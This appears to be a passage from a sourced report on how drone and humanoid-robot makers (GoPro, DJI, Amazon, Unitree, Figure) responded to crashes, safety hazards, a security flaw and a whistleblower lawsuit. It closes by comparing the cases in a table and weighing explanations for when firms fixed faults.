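Unlike Waymo, a company that sells drones has to get its customers to return or update faulty ones. Until they do, the drones can lose power and fall on whatever is below. GoPro, DJI and Amazon have all had drones that lost power in flight. GoPro recalled its drones. DJI announced that it would ground any drone whose owner had not updated it. Amazon, which flies its own fleet, suspended deliveries while it changed the software.

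### GoPro's refund

GoPro, a California company known for its action cameras, began selling its first drone, the Karma, on October 23, 2016. It recalled every Karma 16 days later, on November 8. GoPro (2016) said that it had sold about 2,500 of the drones, that a very small number had lost power during operation, and that it knew of no injuries or property damage. Owners could return the drone to GoPro or the shop for a full refund. GoPro offered no replacements and planned to resume shipping once it had solved the problem.

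A refund removes the danger even if the company has misunderstood the fault, as long as owners return the product. Karma owners had good reason to do so, because the basic model cost $799, according to AppleInsider's *GoPro issues recall of Karma drone, in-flight power loss leads to crashes*.

GoPro also had legal reasons to act fast, since US consumer-product law gave it little time to report a hazard of this kind. Chief executive Nick Woodman said the company was working closely with the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to BrainStation's *GoPro Recalls Karma Drone Due to Random Power Loss* (2016).

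It is less clear whether GoPro was open with investors. The Verge Today's *Gopro karma drone recall announced* (2016) noted that executives had discussed the Karma's production problems on an earnings call the week before without mentioning the power failures. The executives may not have known about the failures yet.

PetaPixel (2017) reported that the cause was a faulty battery clasp. GoPro had relaunched the Karma by August 2017. Because a software update could not fix the clasp, GoPro had to take the drones back or send customers a new part.

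### DJI's compulsory updates

A drone from DJI, a Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, showed the same symptom the next year. DJI launched the Spark, a $500 drone small enough to sit in a palm, in May 2017. Some owners soon complained that their Sparks were shutting down in midair. DJI acknowledged the problem in July, according to Pocket-lint's *Your DJI Spark drone won't work if you don't install this firmware*. On August 21 it announced a firmware update and said that, from September 1, Sparks without the update would not take off.

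IBTimes UK noted that DJI did not say how it would enforce this. A manufacturer can simply add the firmware version to the checks a drone runs before takeoff. The flight computer already checks the battery, sensors and other parts, and it won't start the motors if a check fails. The Spark's batteries run their own firmware, so owners had to update each battery as well as the aircraft, as heliguy (2017) explained.

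Grounding a drone is harder if its owner refuses to update it. Either the old firmware must already be able to block takeoff, or the phone app that the pilot uses to fly must do so. An owner who kept the phone offline might avoid a block that required a new version of the app.

Most recalls are less effective because many owners ignore the notice. A compulsory update avoids this problem. If the block works, every Spark that still flies has the update. But DJI's approach had drawbacks that GoPro's refund did not. Owners could keep flying unpatched Sparks for 11 days after the announcement. They also had to trust DJI's diagnosis, since their drones would be grounded without the update.

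DJI told owners little about that diagnosis. It said the update would improve the battery management system to "optimize power supply during flight." Vanian (2017), in *DJI Spark Drones Won’t Work Without This Crucial Update*, could not tell from this whether the update was a response to the reported failures. DJI never gave a more specific figure than a "small number" of affected owners, according to The Verge Today's *Dji spark drone malfunction firmware fix deadline update*. The same download added support for DJI's video goggles and made the Spark steadier when launched from a hand, according to sUAS News' *DJI Spark owners must update firmware by 1st September 2017* (2017). Bundling a safety fix with new features is normal in software, but it made an urgent repair look like a routine release.

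DJI took the fault seriously enough to warn customers that their drones would become unusable if they missed the update deadline, but it described the fault only in vague terms. The deadline is decent evidence that DJI meant to reach every Spark, but not that the update fixed the fault. No outside body seems to have tested the fix.

On October 26, 2018, the United Kingdom's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), issued a safety notice about DJI's Matrice 200 series, a line of professional drones, after a small number had lost all power in flight and fallen. The CAA (2018) told operators how to install the latest firmware. It also suspended any permission that rested on an Operational Safety Case, a document in which an operator argues that it can safely fly in ways the standard rules don't allow.

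The CAA therefore pressured DJI's customers, who held the permissions. A surveying firm that could no longer fly its usual jobs had a strong reason to install the firmware, and to complain to DJI if the firmware failed. The only pressure on a Spark owner was that the drone would not take off. The CAA later replaced the notice.

### Amazon's test crashes in Oregon

Amazon's drones carry parcels of up to five pounds. No pilot steers the current model, the MK30, which rises on six propellers, flies like a plane and drops its package from about 13 feet. It began deliveries in November 2024 from Tolleson, Arizona, and College Station, Texas.

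On December 16, 2024, an MK30 drone at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, delivered a package to a dummy house and flew back for landing. It was still 217 feet up when it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same from 183 feet.

The NTSB investigated, although nobody was hurt and the crashes happened on a closed range. It attributed the loss of power in one crash to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", a finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article based partly on the board's documents, describes the sequence. The drones measured their height with lidar, which gave false readings. The software then registered a landing and switched off the motors, as it should on the ground.

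Reports disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that there was light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But the board's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. If the day was dry, the fault was more dangerous than Bloomberg's account suggests, because the new software could fail in ordinary weather.

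### The missing backup sensor

Bloomberg also reported that Amazon built the MK30 without the squat switches used on its previous drone, the MK27. These were two metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushed in at touchdown. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected one. Three people told Bloomberg that a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes.

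The reason for the change is unclear. Engineers often remove parts to save weight and money. The MK27 was also meant to be able to land in customers' yards, whereas the MK30 drops packages from the air.

Amazon called the article misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented an accident. She said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27, and that regulators had reviewed the design.

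If the anonymous source described the voting correctly, Amazon's critics have the better argument about these particular crashes. At 200 feet nothing was pressing on the switches, so they would have outvoted the lidar two to one. Amazon is right that this doesn't make the MK27 safer overall, since switches can jam and the two models differ in many other ways. But Amazon's fix supports the critics. Kudrna said the MK30 now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident, which is the kind of cross-check the switches had supplied. She declined to say how the new version worked.

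### The pause and the restart

Amazon stopped deliveries at both sites on January 17, 2025, a month after the crashes. It told Chain Store Age (2025) that it was changing the drone's software and that the Oregon incident was "not the primary reason" for the pause. In a later blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it explained that it had paused because flights in the Arizona desert had shown that dust could interfere with the altitude sensor. Amazon called such a failure highly unlikely and added that "we hadn't encountered any actual safety issues in flights."

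| | Investigators and reporters | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A software update gave false altitude readings, and two drones shut down in midair | Dust could, in extremely rare cases, give inaccurate altitude readings |
| Where | The Oregon test range | The Arizona delivery site |
| Harm so far | Two wrecked drones | No actual safety issue |

Both columns may be true. Amazon could have found the dust problem separately, and its claim about safety holds if it counted only flights to customers. But the dust problem also involves a drone misjudging its height, and two of the company's drones had just fallen about 200 feet for that reason. Presenting the pause as a precaution against dust reframed it around a hazard that Amazon had caught in time instead of the one it had missed.

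Amazon's repair was much better than its explanation. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the company suspended its whole commercial drone service for more than two months and made over 5,000 test flights. The FAA had not grounded the drones, but it had to approve the update before they could return, according to heise online's *After a break of over two months* (2025). The FAA approved it on March 12, and deliveries had resumed by early April.

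Amazon badly damaged another drone in a test during the pause. On February 21, its staff at Pendleton placed a cart in the delivery area to see whether the MK30 could find a safe place to land. While the MK30 hovered, another employee flew a small commercial drone above it. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the result as a collision with substantial damage. Amazon says it designs such trials to push the aircraft to its limits. A crash on an empty range can reveal faults with little harm. The December crashes were more worrying because the motors failed during ordinary landings.

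None of the later MK30 crashes with a known cause repeated the December failure. That is encouraging, given how much the fleet has flown since, but the cause of one 2026 crash is still unknown.

### Two drones and one crane

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, nine minutes apart. The times below come from the board's factual narratives, which the independent website NTSB Reports republishes in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

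| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | A mobile crane arrives at a site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery center |
| 6:58 a.m. | Amazon's ground crew makes its morning rooftop scan and finds nothing in the way |
| 7:30 to 8:00 a.m. | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 a.m. | The first drone leaves on its delivery |
| 9:49 a.m. | Its data stops about 150 feet short of the crane, and the crane operator feels an impact |
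| 9:56 a.m. | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58 a.m. | It hits the crane, which the operator has stopped in order to inspect the damage |

Both drones were wrecked, and a battery fire broke out on the ground. The crane suffered no structural damage. The board recorded no injuries, but a Particle.news summary, *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, mentions local reports that one person was treated for smoke inhalation.

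Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them a day later, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Amazon's internal review found no fault in the drones or their technology. The company added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

The timeline supports Amazon on one point, that more inspections would shorten the time a new obstacle goes unnoticed. Its crew scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up at 7:30 could stand in the flight path for hours before the next scan.

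They don't address two other weaknesses. The MK30 carries equipment meant to detect and avoid obstacles, yet two of them flew into a stationary crane in daylight, with ten miles of visibility. Perhaps Amazon never designed the equipment to detect a thin steel boom. If so, nothing malfunctioned, but the drone still has a serious limitation. The second drone also took off more than seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. A lost signal doesn't always mean a crash, but holding all launches until someone knew what had happened would have saved that drone. Amazon may have since changed its launch rules without announcing it.

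The drones' height at impact is also uncertain. The first drone's data put it about 200 feet above the ground, but the crane operator estimated that the impacts came at 150 to 165 feet. If the operator was right, the drone was flying well below the height its instruments recorded, which would resemble the Oregon fault. But people can judge the height of a sudden impact only roughly. The crane reached about 197 feet, so a drone flying only slightly lower than its data showed could have hit the top. The narratives give these figures but no probable cause.

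The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association thought that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem." Amazon's review attributed them to an unexpected crane. The seven-minute gap favors the association's view, because the crane was no longer unexpected when the second drone left.

### Cables and an apartment building

Amazon expanded quickly after the crane collisions, and more incidents followed.

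On November 18, 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone looks for a clear spot and lands. Amazon reported the incident itself and paid for the cable. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB called the incident a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

On February 4, 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas, and fell smoking onto a walkway. UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas* reports that firefighters found no fire, while the OECD's incident database entry, *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026), mentions a small grass fire. Amazon said it was investigating, but no public explanation of the cause seems to have followed.

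On November 20, 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a home in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, then hit a fiber-optic cable while climbing away. It lost a propeller, came down on a neighbor's roof and got tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed* (2026). The electric company had to cut the power briefly to remove the drone. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB, which had not investigated the Waco incident, joined the FAA in investigating this one, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

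Amazon offered to help repair the roof and gave the homeowner a $100 gift card. It said that this was its first crash near Detroit and that its drones made nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). The remark about Detroit is accurate but unhelpful, because a drone had hit a cable at the same stage of a delivery in Waco, Texas, a year earlier. Whatever Amazon changed after that accident did not prevent a worse version of it.

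The number of flights is a fairer defense. At 6,000 flights a day, the fleet would make about 2.2 million a year, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen roughly twice. Two publicized cable strikes in a year may therefore reflect a low rate, though minor ones could have gone unnoticed. But Amazon wants to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At one strike per million flights, that would mean about 500 cable strikes a year, nearly all of them near homes.

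### Why the companies responded differently

The kind of fault explains the kind of remedy each company used. GoPro had a bad clasp, which it could not fix remotely. DJI and Amazon traced their problems to software or to something that software could manage. The kind of fault doesn't explain how fast each company moved or how much it disclosed. GoPro acted within 16 days even though its remedy was the slower and more expensive kind, while DJI could have grounded the Spark at once but chose to wait.

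The money at stake is part of the answer. Karmas sold for $799 to $1,099, depending on the camera included, so 2,500 of them brought in between $2 million and $2.7 million. GoPro was then forecasting $600 million to $650 million in revenue for the quarter (Reuters, *GoPro to recall about 2,500 Karma drones*, 2016), so full refunds would cost it less than half a percent of that. The recall did more damage to GoPro's plans, because the company had staked much of its recovery on the drone (Vanian, *GoPro Suffers Big Setback With Recall Of Its New Karma Drones*, 2016). Its shares fell between 5 and 10 percent in after-hours trading. Even so, a recall after 16 days cost far less than one after a Christmas season of sales would have.

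Drones were DJI's main business, so refunds for a popular new model would have hurt it more, and the update cost it very little. Drone deliveries were a tiny part of Amazon's sales in early 2025, so it could easily afford to pause them for two months. But that doesn't fully explain the long pause, because deliveries were still a tiny part of sales that October, when Amazon paused them for about a day.

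The length of Amazon's pauses probably depended on the type of fault, not on how visible the crash was. In Arizona, a crane operator, the police and television crews all saw the wreckage, and Amazon restarted deliveries almost immediately. In Oregon, the drones fell on Amazon's own land, and the company later stopped its entire service. Any MK30 with the bad software could fall out of the sky, whereas Amazon could tell itself that the crane was a problem at one address.

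Access to the evidence did affect what the public learned. Anyone with a Karma could examine a loose clasp. The owner of a fallen Spark could film the wreck but could not read the battery's firmware, so DJI's vague description went largely unchallenged. Amazon held both the wreckage and the data from the Oregon crash, and without the NTSB's files, dust might have remained the only public explanation. Because the NTSB investigates some drone crashes that hurt nobody, outsiders learned the cause of Amazon's crash, but they never learned why the Sparks fell.

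The need for permission to fly probably influenced Amazon's repair most. GoPro and DJI could sell a small drone in the United States without asking the FAA to approve its software. Amazon flies under rules for air carriers, and had to show the FAA its altitude fix before restarting. It also needs the agency to amend its operating terms when it expands, as it plans to do according to the FAA's *Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Texas* (2026). Hiding a fault from an agency whose approval it will soon need again would be risky. Uber was in a similar position in Pennsylvania, except that the law requires Amazon to have permission.

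Permission from neighbors matters too. Amazon closed its College Station site in August 2025 after residents had long complained about the noise. In October 2026 it paused a plan for Connecticut when officials raised questions about noise, wildlife and public involvement (Ryan, 2026, *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan*). Amazon had resumed deliveries far sooner after the crane collisions, though a company loses less by delaying a plan than by stopping a service customers already use.

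The FAA's influence may shrink. Its proposed Part 108 rule would greatly expand commercial drone flights and rely on automated systems to avoid obstacles, according to Daleo's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*. Pilots' groups have cited the MK30's crashes as a reason to slow down. If the final rule lets companies open new routes without a separate approval for each, Amazon will less often have to convince the agency that its last fix worked.

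## Humanoid robots from Unitree and Figure

Makers of humanoid robots rarely need permission to carry on after a failure, unlike Amazon, which had to satisfy the FAA before its drones could fly again. US workplace and product rules require few reports about humanoid robots, and some of the best-known incidents happened in China, where those rules don't apply. As a result, most of what the public knows about humanoid failures comes from bystanders' videos, independent security researchers and one lawsuit.

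Unitree, based in Hangzhou, China, sells robot dogs and humanoids, including the child-sized G1 and the taller H1. Its public record since 2025 is short.

| Event | Who made it public | Unitree's public answer | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: an H1 lurches at a festival crowd | Spectators | None known | Unconfirmed | None known |
| May 2025: an H1 thrashes while hanging from a crane | Social media users | None known | Unconfirmed | None known |
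| September 2025: a security flaw in four models | Two independent researchers | Most fixes complete, release to follow | Explained by the researchers | Announced by Unitree |
| June 2026: a G1 kicks a child | Social media users | None known | Probably a programmed move | None known |
| October 2026: an H2-X loses part of a leg | Social media users | None by October 25 | Unconfirmed | None known |

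### Robots that lurched, thrashed and kicked

The festival video shows an H1 in a bright jacket stumbling toward people behind a barrier before staff pull it back. The organizers reportedly called it a simple robot failure. A walking robot that starts to topple takes quick steps in the direction of the fall to get its feet back under its weight. This would look like a charge to anyone standing in its way, and many viewers took the stumble for an attack.

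In the May video, an H1 hanging from a small crane flails its arms and legs while two men back away. A likely explanation emerged that summer, when Cix Liv, whose company REK stages robot fights, posted a similar video of an H1. Liv said his team had run full-body control software while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such software relies on resistance from the floor, and without that resistance its corrections can become increasingly violent. Nobody has confirmed that the same thing happened in May.

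In the next widely shared incident, in early June 2026, a humanoid in a blue clown wig kicked a small boy in the stomach at an event in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) relays the *Shanghai Daily*'s report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother called the staff "slow to react." *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) identifies the robot as a G1. Its subheading adds that engineers said the robot was working "as intended," but the article names no engineers and gives no source for this.

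The robot may still have done what its operator programmed it to do. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that it was performing a martial arts routine at an amusement park and that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. In that case, the hazard was that nothing kept the boy away or stopped the kick when he came near. The organizers could have put up a barrier, and Unitree could have made the G1 halt a routine when a person comes within reach. Neither is known to have done so since the incident.

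Lim also reports that a G1 had injured a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province. If that is right, the same model hurt two children in about three months in much the same way, and Unitree and its customers should have taken the March injury as a warning. Chinese rules require companies to report consumer products that may cause serious injury, but those rules may not cover a robot performing at a commercial event.

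The published figures for the G1's strength don't show how dangerous the kick was. Lim gives a kicking force of about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. Prada quotes a torque of more than 100 newton-meters at the joints. Neither figure measures the force of a blow, which depends on how fast the leg is moving and how abruptly the body stops it. If the leg acted like a 3-kilogram weight moving at 5 meters per second, and the boy's stomach stopped it within 5 centimeters, the average force would be 750 newtons, more than seven times Lim's figure.

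In October, a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg after botching a side flip in a kung fu demonstration at the company's own event in Hangzhou, the day after Unitree unveiled the model. Unitree had not commented three days later and did not reply to a reporter, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The failed stunt was minor, but Unitree intends the H2-X for security and rescue work and has released a video of it kicking in a car door, so a loss of control near a crowd could be much worse than the accident in Xinjiang.

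There is too little evidence to judge whether Unitree repairs physical faults like these. It may have corrected some in routine software updates, or it may have done nothing.

### The security flaw

Unitree did respond publicly to a security flaw. On September 20, 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a weakness in the wireless setup feature of the G1, the H1 and two Unitree robot dogs. Someone nearby could use it to take complete control of a robot, which could then attack other robots within wireless range.

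Makris and Finisterre said they contacted Unitree in May. By their account, the company exchanged some messages with them but made little progress, then stopped replying in July. Makris told *IEEE Spectrum* that he and Finisterre had already had bad experiences with Unitree over an earlier flaw in one of its robot dogs. Unitree has not published its side of the correspondence.

Nine days after the researchers published, Unitree said on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. It credited the discovery to "some users" and did not mention that anyone had warned it months earlier. The timing suggests that publication forced Unitree to respond, although it may have started on the fixes before then, since it said most were already done.

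The statement described updates that customers did not yet have. Outsiders could test the updates by trying the original attack on updated robots of every affected model. Without published results from such tests, owners have to rely on Unitree's word.

Unitree commented on the flaw but not the kick, perhaps because it could not plausibly dispute the flaw. Anyone with an affected robot and the researchers' notes could reproduce it, and no event organizer shared the blame. Universities and companies that kept these robots on their premises also had reason to demand a fix.

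### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Makris and Finisterre were trying to follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company confirms it and prepares a patch, and the two sides publish once customers can protect themselves. If the company stalls, the researcher may publish anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which can act as a go-between, normally publishes after 45 days.

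The deadline gives a company a reason to act even when no law requires it to. Publication also puts owners at risk until a patch arrives, because attackers can read the details too. Makris and Finisterre waited about four months before publishing, longer than either of those standard periods, so Unitree had a fair chance to act first.

Nothing quite like this exists for physical hazards. The closest US equivalent is SaferProducts.gov, a public database run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission where anyone can report a dangerous consumer product. The commission tries to send each report to the manufacturer within five business days and generally publishes it ten business days later, with any comments the manufacturer wants included. The company therefore gets advance notice and a deadline, as in software. But the commission does not verify each report, the deadline is too short for most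 repairs, and the database doesn't cover machines made only for factories.

Physical hazards are also harder for outsiders to prove. A security researcher can often demonstrate a flaw on a single robot or a copy of its software. Showing that a humanoid sometimes kicks without warning may require the robot, a safe place to test it and many hours of operation. The manufacturer's employees are the most likely to have all three, and they risk their jobs if they speak out.

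However, there is less reason to keep a physical hazard secret while the company works on a repair. Details of a security flaw help attackers, whereas a warning that a robot can't detect a child beside it mainly helps parents and event staff. A disclosure system for physical hazards could therefore warn the public immediately while still giving the company time to make the repair.

### The lawsuit against Figure

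Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at Figure, a San Jose company developing humanoids for factories and homes, was one of the insiders who could see such hazards. Figure fired him on September 2, 2025, and he sued on November 21 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). No court has ruled on whether his allegations are true.

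Gruendel alleges that when he arrived in the fall of 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures for its robots, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. He also alleges that the only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing, Gizmodo reported.

His most serious technical claim concerns impact tests on the Figure 02, the company's main model at the time. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, reports his allegation that the force of the robot's blows was twenty times higher than the threshold of pain. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that he also alleged it was more than double the force needed to break an adult skull. These figures are hard to interpret without the test conditions, such as how fast the robot was moving and whether its software would normally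 allow that speed near people.

Ordinary factory robots can also kill a person, so strength alone isn't a defect, but factories usually put them behind fences. Gruendel's complaint is that Figure planned to put its robots in homes, and let employees stand near them, without reliable ways to detect people or stop the machines.

He describes two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot gashed a stainless-steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. In the other, a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Accounts of the lawsuit differ on the depth of the gash, which Mike Kalil and Notebookcheck put at a quarter of an inch and Robotics and Automation News puts at three-quarters.

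Even if both events happened as Gruendel says, Figure would not have had to report them to workplace regulators, because nobody was hurt. An internal log might have been the only lasting record, and he alleges that Figure had no formal one.

#### The safety plan shown to investors

Gruendel says chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg at first approved a detailed safety plan. He alleges that Figure presented such a plan to investors and that Edelberg greatly weakened it after the funding round closed. He also says the company gave up on certifying its emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

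Figure announced more than $1 billion in new funding that September, at a valuation of $39 billion, so the allegation could matter to investors as well as employees. Mike Kalil describes it as an accusation that Figure defrauded investors. Notebookcheck says more cautiously that the conduct could be interpreted as fraudulent.

But Gruendel is suing over his dismissal, not for fraud. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three claims under California law. Two rest on statutes against retaliation, and the third rests on the rule that an employer may not fire someone for upholding an important public interest, such as workplace safety. The court could decide all three without determining whether Figure misled its investors.

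#### Figure's answer

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court.

Gruendel says Figure gave him a different reason at the time, a change in business direction. He also says he had recently received a raise and that his July 29 review, five weeks before the firing, praised his "continued growth and impact." If the documents confirm his account, Figure will have to explain why its stated reason changed and what went wrong in those five weeks.

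The timing helps Gruendel's case. One of the statutes presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, and he alleges that Figure fired him days after his most detailed written warnings. Figure can rebut the presumption with evidence that it had a legitimate reason to fire him.

Figure could also cite a June 2025 LinkedIn post in which Gruendel wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first. However, that post was about the robot's battery, which has little to do with how hard the robot can hit someone.

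A verdict for either Gruendel or Figure would not establish whether the robots were dangerous. The main whistleblower statute protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, even if they turn out to be wrong, and a company can have good grounds to fire someone whose warnings are correct.

No trial had tested the claims by December 6, 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). If the two sides settle, the impact data may never become public. The OECD's incident database has an entry on the case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), but the entry summarizes the allegations and does not independently support them.

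Figure has since moved to a new model, the Figure 03. In September 2026 it said that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56 percent, in 30 homes where they had not trained. This completion rate doesn't measure how often the robots hit something or came close to a person. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations. Adcock says Figure will sell to consumers only after proving the robots safe and reliable, but that statement doesn't specify what would count as proof.

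### Safety standards for robots that balance

A manufacturer could normally answer that question by testing its product against a published standard, but the established standards for industrial robots assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. That is true of a fixed arm, which stops moving. A two-legged robot, however, falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency button, so it needs a way to stop without collapsing, such as sitting down under control.

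In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, whether they use legs or wheels. Because it covers only industrial robots, it would not by itself settle what is safe in a home.

ISO's older guidance on robots that share a workspace with people sets force limits for different parts of the body, based partly on pain research. That is probably why Gruendel compared Figure's test results with a pain threshold. The guidance gives no acceptable level for a blow to the skull or face, so to meet it a humanoid has to avoid hitting anyone's head, not just hit more gently.

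*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found that the main standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, and fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

While there is no settled standard for robots working near people, a company can keep its robots behind barriers, as Agility Robotics had to do with its earlier Digit humanoids. A barrier protects people even when the software fails, but it takes up space and limits what the robot can do. Customers won't buy large numbers of robots that each need their own enclosure, so companies have a commercial reason to make them safe without one.

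In September 2026 Agility unveiled the Digit 5, which the company says can work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and software to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. The same article says humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safely the Digit 5 will behave without them.

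## What decided whether robotics firms fixed the fault

Rules alone do not seem to ensure that firms fix faults. Makers of humanoid robots have few reporting duties and almost no verified repairs to show. But Tesla has reported thousands of crashes and Waymo needs permits, and NHTSA has still had to ask whether their remedies worked. The table compares the cases on the same five questions.

| Case | What failed | Who held the evidence | What the firm had to report | What it said | What it changed, and the proof |
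|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Tracking and braking software, operator oversight | Uber, then the NTSB | Nothing to Arizona before testing | Little at first, then a candid safety report | Software, staffing and management; own simulation and limited road tests |
| Cruise, 2023 | Response after a collision | Cruise | Crashes, with post-crash details | Left out the dragging | Patch; never used in driverless service |
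| Tesla Autopilot | Checks on driver attention | Tesla, and NHTSA in confidence | Crashes | Disputed the defect | Patch; similar crashes afterward |
| Tesla FSD | Red lights, wrong lanes, poor visibility | Tesla, and NHTSA in confidence | Crashes | Drivers must supervise | One local fix and a partial update; no recall |
| Waymo, school buses | Software priorities, remote assistance | Waymo and school districts | The defect, once Waymo had identified it | Explained the cause | Patch; more violations afterward |
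| Waymo, freeway closures | Recognition and avoidance of closed lanes | Waymo and police | The defect, once Waymo had identified it | Explained the cause, later called new cases "largely isolated" | Patch; cars entered closures again |
| GoPro Karma | Battery clasp | GoPro and owners | Serious product hazards | Announced the power loss | Refunds; returned drones could do no harm |
| DJI Spark | Battery power | DJI | Serious product hazards | Gave few details | Compulsory update; no known outside test |
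| Amazon, Oregon | Altitude software | Amazon, then the NTSB | Its fix, to the FAA | Stressed dust in Arizona | New software; FAA approval and no known repeat |
| Amazon, crane | Detection of a new obstacle | Amazon and the crane crew | Answers to federal investigators | Found no fault in the drones | More inspections; no known outside test |
| Unitree, kick | Probably a programmed move near a child | Bystanders | Probably nothing | Nothing known | Nothing known |
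| Unitree, security | Wireless setup | Outside researchers | No known duty | Most fixes complete | Announced patches; no published outside test |
| Figure | Alleged lack of safeguards | Figure and a former employee | Nothing unless someone was hurt | Called the claims false | Nothing confirmed |

Amazon's repair after the Oregon crashes has the best evidence that it worked, and GoPro's refund removed the danger from every returned drone. Most of the other firms made a relevant change, but either nobody outside the firm tested it or the same behavior returned. Thirteen cases are too few for statistics, especially with several from the same company, but they are enough to rule out some simple explanations.

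### Five explanations

Stronger outside evidence of a failure did not reliably lead to a better repair. Unitree announced fixes for a security flaw nine days after researchers published an attack that others could reproduce. But the widely shared video of a robot kicking a child led to no known change, and Amazon made its best repair after crashes on a closed range. Outside evidence had a clearer effect on what firms admitted. Cruise told city officials about the dragging only after they had seen it on video and asked.

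More of the repairs fit the explanation that firms fixed faults when a permit was at stake. Amazon needed the FAA's approval, Uber needed Pennsylvania's goodwill, and Cruise filed its recall nine days after California suspended its permit. Tesla's driver assistance and the humanoids need no comparable permission, and their repairs are incomplete or unknown. GoPro is the main exception, since it recalled the Karma within 16 days even though it had no permit at stake.

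Companies that needed permits still did not always fix faults well. Cruise drove for three weeks with a fault its leaders knew about, Amazon planned to resume flights two days after the crane crashes, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the patch. In each case, the company could keep operating without first proving that it had solved the problem. By contrast, Amazon had to satisfy the FAA with its altitude fix before restarting deliveries, and that requirement probably did more for safety than the permit alone.

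How readily firms acted depended mainly on the cost of the remedy. DJI, Tesla and Waymo could send their patches cheaply, and GoPro had sold too few drones for refunds to cost it much. Carmakers followed a similar pattern before remote patches existed. *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) found that the six largest manufacturers were more likely to initiate inexpensive recalls between 1980 and 1998. The government tended to initiate larger, less hazardous recalls that involved older models and financially weak firms.

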